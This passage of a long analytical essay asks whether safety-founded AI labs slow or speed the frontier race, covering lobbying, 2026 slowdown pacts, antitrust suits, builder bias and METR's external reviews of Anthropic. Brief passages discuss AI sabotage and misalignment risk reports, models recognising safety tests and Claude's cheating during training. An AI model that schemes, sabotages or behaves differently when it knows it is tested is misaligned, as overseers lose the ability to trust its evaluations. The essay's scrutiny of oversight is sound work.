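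Amodei's main evidence for a "race to the top" is that rivals adopt a responsible practice after a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care. He also thinks the strategy makes other companies race towards both superintelligence and better safety. Since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race to superintelligence. Amodei admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which makes it harder to justify being first.

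### Lobbying

If voluntary restraint mostly lets someone else take the lead, laws matter more than setting an example. Safety-founded companies have often taken different sides on legislation.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The AI Now Institute writes that Anthropic "waffled", first opposing the bill and then giving it hedged support. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic had offered in a July 2024 letter to support the bill if legislators made changes. It asked them to narrow the grounds for lawsuits and drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, and they dropped the agency. The following month, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but added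 that "we are not certain of this".

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, the company warned that engineers would leave California and argued that the federal government should make the rules. A year earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Google also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, a limit that none of Anthropic's requests had affected. Anthropic therefore weakened the bill but probably did not cause the veto.

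Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to him in August, asking that California treat companies that met federal or European rules as complying with its own.

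SB 53 is the best example of a safety-founded company helping to bind its rivals, because it turned a practice that Anthropic had pioneered into a legal duty. But the law does not require outside audits or let anyone block a release, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that takes in billions every quarter.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safety rules.

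In his November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also thought that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The essay is hard to reconcile with the draft bill that had leaked from Anthropic the month before, which would have overridden many state laws. The company may have changed its mind after the criticism.

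Some critics on the right think Amodei's proposals are meant to exclude competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to an approval process that drug companies design to be so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. It objects in particular to letting the government block models that fail safety tests, on the grounds that this would hurt developers of open-source AI. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 fits his description, since it places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Compulsory testing is a harder case because it would delay Anthropic's own models, but would also remove some of the company's cheapest competition if it effectively banned free models.

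### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In the race model, teams can agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggested such agreements, along with mergers and joint projects, but competition law discourages all three. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that companies might avoid even useful cooperation, such as testing one another's models, for fear of prosecution. After Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June 2026, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that antitrust law might forbid it.

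When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not propose halting training. He thought that if they slowed down together, none would lose its commercial advantage.

Other leaders agreed quickly. Musk posted that "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model that week to strengthen its safeguards, so Anthropic's essay can't have caused that decision. Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported the same day that OpenAI would match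 the promise, a decision the essay probably did cause. The evaluators were to have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

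On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, arguing that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they accuse the companies of breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors, and want triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They rely on public statements and press reports, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

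The lawsuit shows that the legal risk was real, but it is poor evidence that anyone slowed down, since executives can agree in public that slowing down would be wise without doing it.

It is less clear how much that risk explains. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law already covers such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the companies' request as a ruse. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging"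 (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). An exemption that lets companies agree to be careful may also let them agree to compete less.

The government preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

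Two months later Anthropic took a small step alone. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's measures limit recursive self-improvement but don't end it, because the company can still use older models for the same research, and the new one after two weeks.

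Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time each measure would gain. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days after each improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

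He thinks the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. He welcomed the waiting period as practice but wants a pause and an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h is closer to what Amodei proposes.

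Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the company was giving up much.

### Telling the two effects apart

Nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without OpenAI, or the 2020s without Anthropic. The field would have advanced anyway because of cheaper computing power and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The founders would have worked somewhere else, perhaps on the same things. A company that sped up the race in 2022 could also still help to slow it in 2027.

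Much of the usual evidence is consistent with safety-founded companies either slowing the race or speeding it. Investment in AI would probably have grown without them, and governments were asking for safety frameworks whether or not Anthropic had one. Executives can call for caution while their companies carry on as before, so such calls are weak evidence that these companies slow the race.

A better test is what rivals did soon after a safety-founded company acted, and whether they had another reason to do it. So far, this evidence points more towards acceleration than slowing. Google was reluctant to release its chatbot until OpenAI released one. The best comparable evidence of slowing is OpenAI's promise on evaluators, because it came within a day of Anthropic's and no law required it. But OpenAI has not yet had to give up a lead because of that promise, whereas Google changed its main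 product plans.

The 14-day wait could be a fairer test. It uses up some research time, no law requires it, and embedded evaluators could check that a company kept to it. If OpenAI and Google adopt one too, Anthropic's example will be the most likely explanation. If they instead use the time to catch up, Anthropic will have repeated its experience of 2022.

Internal records would help more than further essays. Musk's lawsuit made public Altman's 2015 email about Google, which is better evidence of why OpenAI joined the race than its founding announcement. The subscribers filed their suit without any internal documents, but if the court eventually orders the companies to produce them, outsiders may learn whether the September talks changed anyone's plans.

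## Why builders may misjudge the safety of their own work

Internal records could show what a company's managers believed when they released or delayed a model, but not whether they were right. There are several reasons to expect builders to mistake a dangerous system for a safe one more often than other people with the same knowledge would.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

Few people can check claims about a frontier model themselves, so most must decide whom to trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between two specialists who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, and the public has some evidence of each kind about AI builders.

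| Evidence | What the public has for AI builders |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and their answers to critics | Many essays and debates, though much of the supporting data stays inside the companies |
| Agreement from other experts | Many opinions, often from people who have worked together |
| Credentials and ratings by other specialists | Degrees in machine learning, but no recognised qualification in making superintelligence safe |
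| Interests and biases | Fairly good information about shares and salaries, less about loyalties |
| Track record | A record with existing models, none with superintelligence |

Goldman doubted that laypeople could assess technical arguments directly. They may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some sign that the first knows more. But a practised debater can give the same impression. Both sides of the argument over AI have had more than twenty years to prepare their answers, so this test doesn't separate them very well.

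A second expert's agreement adds evidence that a system is safe only if the expert is more likely to agree when it is safe than when it is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company researcher calls 80% of safe systems safe, but also 40% of dangerous ones. Her approval is twice as likely if the system is safe, so someone who was 50% confident of its safety should now be 67% confident. If a colleague endorses 90% of whatever she approves, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement should leave that confidence at 67%. If a second, equally reliable researcher had instead approved the system independently, confidence should rise to 80%. Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does alone.

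Outsiders can discover people's interests relatively easily and use them to judge how believable a statement is. When Evan Hubinger says that his employer, Anthropic, has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, he is speaking against his financial interest, so his statement deserves more weight than a reassurance from him would.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know the subject. AI companies can build this kind of record by predicting, for example, how well a filter will block misuse, but they can't do so for superintelligence until someone has built it.

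### Who ends up building

Builders as a group can be too optimistic even if none of them is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined several groups that care only about the common good. Each can start a project that would affect everyone, and does so if it estimates that the project would do more good than harm. If the project is in fact harmful, it will still go ahead if just one group overestimates its value by enough. Bostrom and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

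Suppose building advanced AI is really worth −1, where 0 means that it makes the world neither better nor worse. Each group's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group builds if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With N groups, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.84^N, which is 58% for five groups and 82% for ten.

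In this example, the groups that build estimate the value of building at about +0.5 on average. They are as honest and able as the groups that hold back, but someone who surveyed only builders would conclude that building was a good idea. By the same reasoning, AI builders are more likely than other informed people to have underestimated the danger or overestimated what they can do about it. Overestimating their own influence seems the more likely mistake at Anthropic, since Hubinger and others there openly call the danger serious.

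Bostrom and colleagues gave a historical example that resembles the reasoning of today's builders. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and chose to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

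The model assumes that the project is equally valuable whoever carries it out, which safety-founded builders deny. It also fits the first builder better than later ones, since a newcomer to an existing race has to estimate the value of joining it. But selection can affect that estimate too, because if many groups consider joining, those that do are likely to include the ones that most overestimate how much safer they are than their rivals.

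The groups' errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the five groups share half of the variance in their errors, the chance that at least one builds falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16%, the same as for a single group. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both have founders who came from OpenAI, and the three companies' staff read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. This overlap weakens the curse, but it also makes agreement among the companies poor evidence that they are right.

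Groups can correct for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. In a case where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, Bostrom and colleagues found that two groups should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four groups about 1. Groups can also decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped their work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules at a conference the following year.

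A vote among AI builders would not be a fair substitute for a vote of everyone concerned. Groups that thought building was a bad idea never acquired the means to do it, so OpenAI would have a vote and MIRI would not. Bostrom and colleagues recognised this problem and left open who should vote.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without general approval usually do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discussed this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They replied that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the rest. It also matters whether others can repair the damage. A rash newspaper article seldom does permanent harm, whereas Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 led to the destruction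 of large areas of farmland.

### When the calculation is wrong

A builder's risk estimate can mislead even if its authors had no wish to build anything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then

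P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and a disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

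Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. A safety analysis found no significant risk. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the analysis would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 × 10^−7. Even on their generous assumption that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered a reason to think it was that low. The legal analysis used a much higher chance of a flaw,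 between one in a hundred and one in ten, based partly on how often published papers contain statistical errors.

Physicists had already made such a mistake. The safety report for an earlier American collider relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people could observe only a world that had survived, so this survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. It turned out to be harmless, since their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

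The argument doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, since the chance of disaster given a flaw is largely a guess. It also matters only when the estimated risk is very small. If a builder already puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of error in the reasoning hardly changes the total. But a company that calls a new model almost certainly safe might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its assessment is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about one in 10,000.

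Ord and colleagues recommended adding arguments that would not fail for the same reason. The collider's analysts did this for black holes. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, that it would probably keep its electric charge if it didn't, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out a danger to the Earth even if both claims were wrong. An AI company that runs ten similar tests gains much less, because a model that recognises one of them as a test may recognise them all. Ord and colleagues also suggested appointing a "red" team to argue that a danger exists, since people who hope for a particular answer tend to find it.

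### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the best statistics on what happens when a company studies its own product. Goldman cited research on economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined many such comparisons. It found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies found that a treatment worked,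 about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of method, and the sponsored studies more often did well at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers concluded that the bias must enter in ways that the usual checks don't detect. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several they suggested, including the choice of question, the selective reporting of good results and "spin" in the conclusions.

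Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies prefer to fund large trials of drugs that already look promising. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. However, the pattern has lasted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of industry-sponsored trials with mixed funding.

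Like drug companies, AI companies choose which dangers to test for, how hard to look, what score counts as alarming and which results to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described a large review process in which comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a paper would look. He said this also affected which projects people were willing to start. These accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but they describe the kind of selective reporting that the medical reviewers suspected. Checking only whether published experiments followed good procedure would not reveal it.

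### Boeing's safety inspectors

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified as safe in 2017. In each case a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation, found that Boeing had let its MCAS flight-control software act on the reading of a single sensor and had not classed the software as critical to safety. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct any malfunction, although most of them did not know that the software existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds,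 but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, whom it authorised to check that designs met the rules. In 2016 one of them asked within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. These two problems later brought down two planes. Boeing did not change the design enough to solve them, and the employee did not pass his concerns to the FAA. Boeing was under heavy pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule to compete with Airbus.

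Unlike an honest misjudgement, the Boeing case involved people who had noticed the danger, but their knowledge did not reach anyone both willing and able to act on it. A company's official view of its own safety can be less accurate than its engineers' views. The same might happen at an AI company whose researchers see a warning sign in the week before a launch.

The FAA was not a reliable check either. Its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts after Boeing objected. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% did not believe it would address safety concerns.

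This is a single case, and Democratic staff wrote the report knowing the outcome. They did not compare the 737 MAX with aircraft that went through delegated certification and flew safely. But the case is still a reason not to rely too much on track records. Boeing had been building 737s for half a century, and an airline that followed Goldman's advice in 2017 would have had good reason to trust the company. AI companies change their products far more between generations than Boeing changed the 737.

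### A close community

Builders might correct one another's errors if they came from different backgrounds and argued freely. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) doubt that the AI safety field is so varied in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and human extinction had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

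They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from the same circle and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety research on the community's forums. At every stage she meets people who share the assumptions that brought her there. Holden Karnofsky raised a similar worry in 2012 when he criticised the Singularity Institute for hiring people who already agreed with it.

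Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community forms and spreads its beliefs, but that description can't show that the beliefs are false. Medical researchers also train together, read the same journals and compete for the same grants, and this alone doesn't make their findings wrong. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine rival groups as closely, such as researchers who focus on AI's present harms, so their work doesn't show that the safety community is unusually closed.

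Researchers in the San Francisco area also often have friends, former colleagues or partners at the companies whose work they study, according to Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is the large AI safety donor Coefficient Giving. Its reporter thinks these ties make it easy to mistake groupthink for truth.

Builders may misjudge safety in either direction. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming by AI systems, meaning the pursuit of hidden goals, with the 1970s studies of apes' language. They think a tight-knit group that expects AI systems to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. If so, the community exaggerates some dangers, but its members could still trust their own solutions too much. A builder who made both mistakes would be strongly convinced, without justification, that only his company could be trusted.

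Members of the community say they have good reasons to work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years elsewhere. Academic reviewers are overworked, and some pass the job to ChatGPT. On forums such as LessWrong, researchers can get detailed criticism soon after they post. Many also believe they need to be at a company to study the best models.

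These answers justify speed better than they justify talking mainly to one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places, including that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. In Goldman's terms, comments on a forum are good evidence only if some commenters might have reached a different conclusion.

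The community's funding has become more varied. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that traces the field's funding, finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023. Governments are less likely than a single donor to favour one set of ideas, though they may still hire their experts from the same small group.

### Why outsiders may do no better

A builder who accepts most of this can still doubt that outsiders would judge better. Outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, but they know less. They often can't examine a model's training the way Anthropic's researchers did when they discovered the effects of Claude's cheating, and they may not know which questions to ask.

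Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices. This counts against builders who claim that their expertise makes them objective, but it applies equally to experts who oppose them.

Critics of the builders are self-selected too. People who consider the danger trivial seldom spend years studying it, while those who think it overwhelming may refuse to work at an AI company or leave to campaign against one. Sceptics of AI risk also choose their subject, and some have companies or reputations that depend on the danger being small. A journalist looking for the most and least worried experts will easily find both, but neither will be typical of people who know the field.

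Outsiders with power could also be too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. If each of five agencies could veto a new model, and each made independent errors like those in the earlier example, all five would approve a model worth +1 only 42% of the time. Blocking it might mean a delayed medicine or a missed improvement in safety. A single agency with good information or a majority vote would do better.

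These points make it unreasonable to replace the builders' judgement with that of whoever disagrees with them, but they are a weaker argument for letting the builders judge alone. Independent researchers test drugs competently because governments and charities pay for their trials, and FAA engineers recognised unsafe designs before their managers overruled them. Much of what AI outsiders lack is access, which companies can grant and governments can require. Builders can act on their own mistaken judgements, while critics without a veto must persuade someone else before their mistakes can do harm.

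## What outside reviewers have found

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders examine more of their work. But reviewers usually start from the company's own report on its model, so it helps to know first how a company produces that report.

### How a company assesses itself

In a self-assessment, a company defines a dangerous level of ability, tests its model, decides whether the model has reached that level, and publishes a report. Anthropic did this for biological weapons before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

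Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could give someone serious help in making a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anyone can read and object to these definitions, but Anthropic can rewrite them. It reworded CB-2 in 2026 and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, this let Anthropic apply its old arguments to the new wording without repeating the analysis.

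Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a test in which Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work on hard scientific problems with Mythos 5.2's help. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of 16 on the rare earths problem) said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

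An outsider would struggle to repeat this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model comes in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but has strong biology filters, and organisations must apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. It found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but prone to citing research that was only superficially relevant and to overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic did not make clear what result would have changed it, and he calls such judgements "a function of vibes". Outsiders know that 15 days and a feasibility score of 3 were acceptable, but they can't tell whether 30 days and a score of 5 would be. If a company doesn't set the threshold in advance,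 it can keep deciding that the latest improvement is too small to matter.

Outsiders can therefore check the definition and the reasoning fairly well, but they have to trust the company about the tests and about whether the safeguards it describes are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of these safeguards had been off for eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

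From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the contractors who rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access without these filters. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out someone trying to make even a known weapon. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the usual reviews could not detect the problem. Anthropic later had another Claude model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

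Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra protection in May 2025, but from the start tens of thousands of people could use the model without the filters. This weakens one of the better items on the company's record, though Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, since outsiders would probably never have found out. An inspector who checked which traffic the filters covered might have found the gap within weeks, but no one could have found it from the published reports alone.

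### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that developed the basic idea behind safety frameworks, has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims. Its standard policy is to take no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. It is independent of Anthropic but belongs to the same small community. It began inside an organisation that Paul Christiano founded, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

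The first of these reviews, in October 2025, was a practice run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude contributing to a catastrophe by acting on its own. METR, which received drafts both with and without redactions, agreed with Anthropic's assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

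METR was more critical the following spring. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report.

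METR's unfavourable verdict on the report did not show that the models were dangerous, because a weak report can still reach a true conclusion. But METR's willingness to publish such a verdict on a company whose cooperation it needs makes its favourable verdicts more informative.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

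METR's pre-release tests are also fairly small. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It could use the model for ten working days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined the model's ability to do AI research and did not cover biology. It judged the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. In both cases Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording.

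### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access between August and October 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

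In a study of how much AI was speeding up AI development, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its best estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

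These numbers matter because Anthropic watches for a lasting doubling in the pace of its development that is due to AI. If the overall pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1), which is below the threshold. At 2.25 times the old pace, AI's contribution would reach the threshold of 2 (1 + 0.8 × 1.25). Since 2.25 is well inside METR's confidence interval, nobody can be confident whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

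Anthropic sounded more confident in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to 2.

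METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2.

The public can't check METR's reasoning very well either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and publishing it might have made the race worse. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders still have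 to trust METR about much of the evidence, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They used developer access, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings that August.

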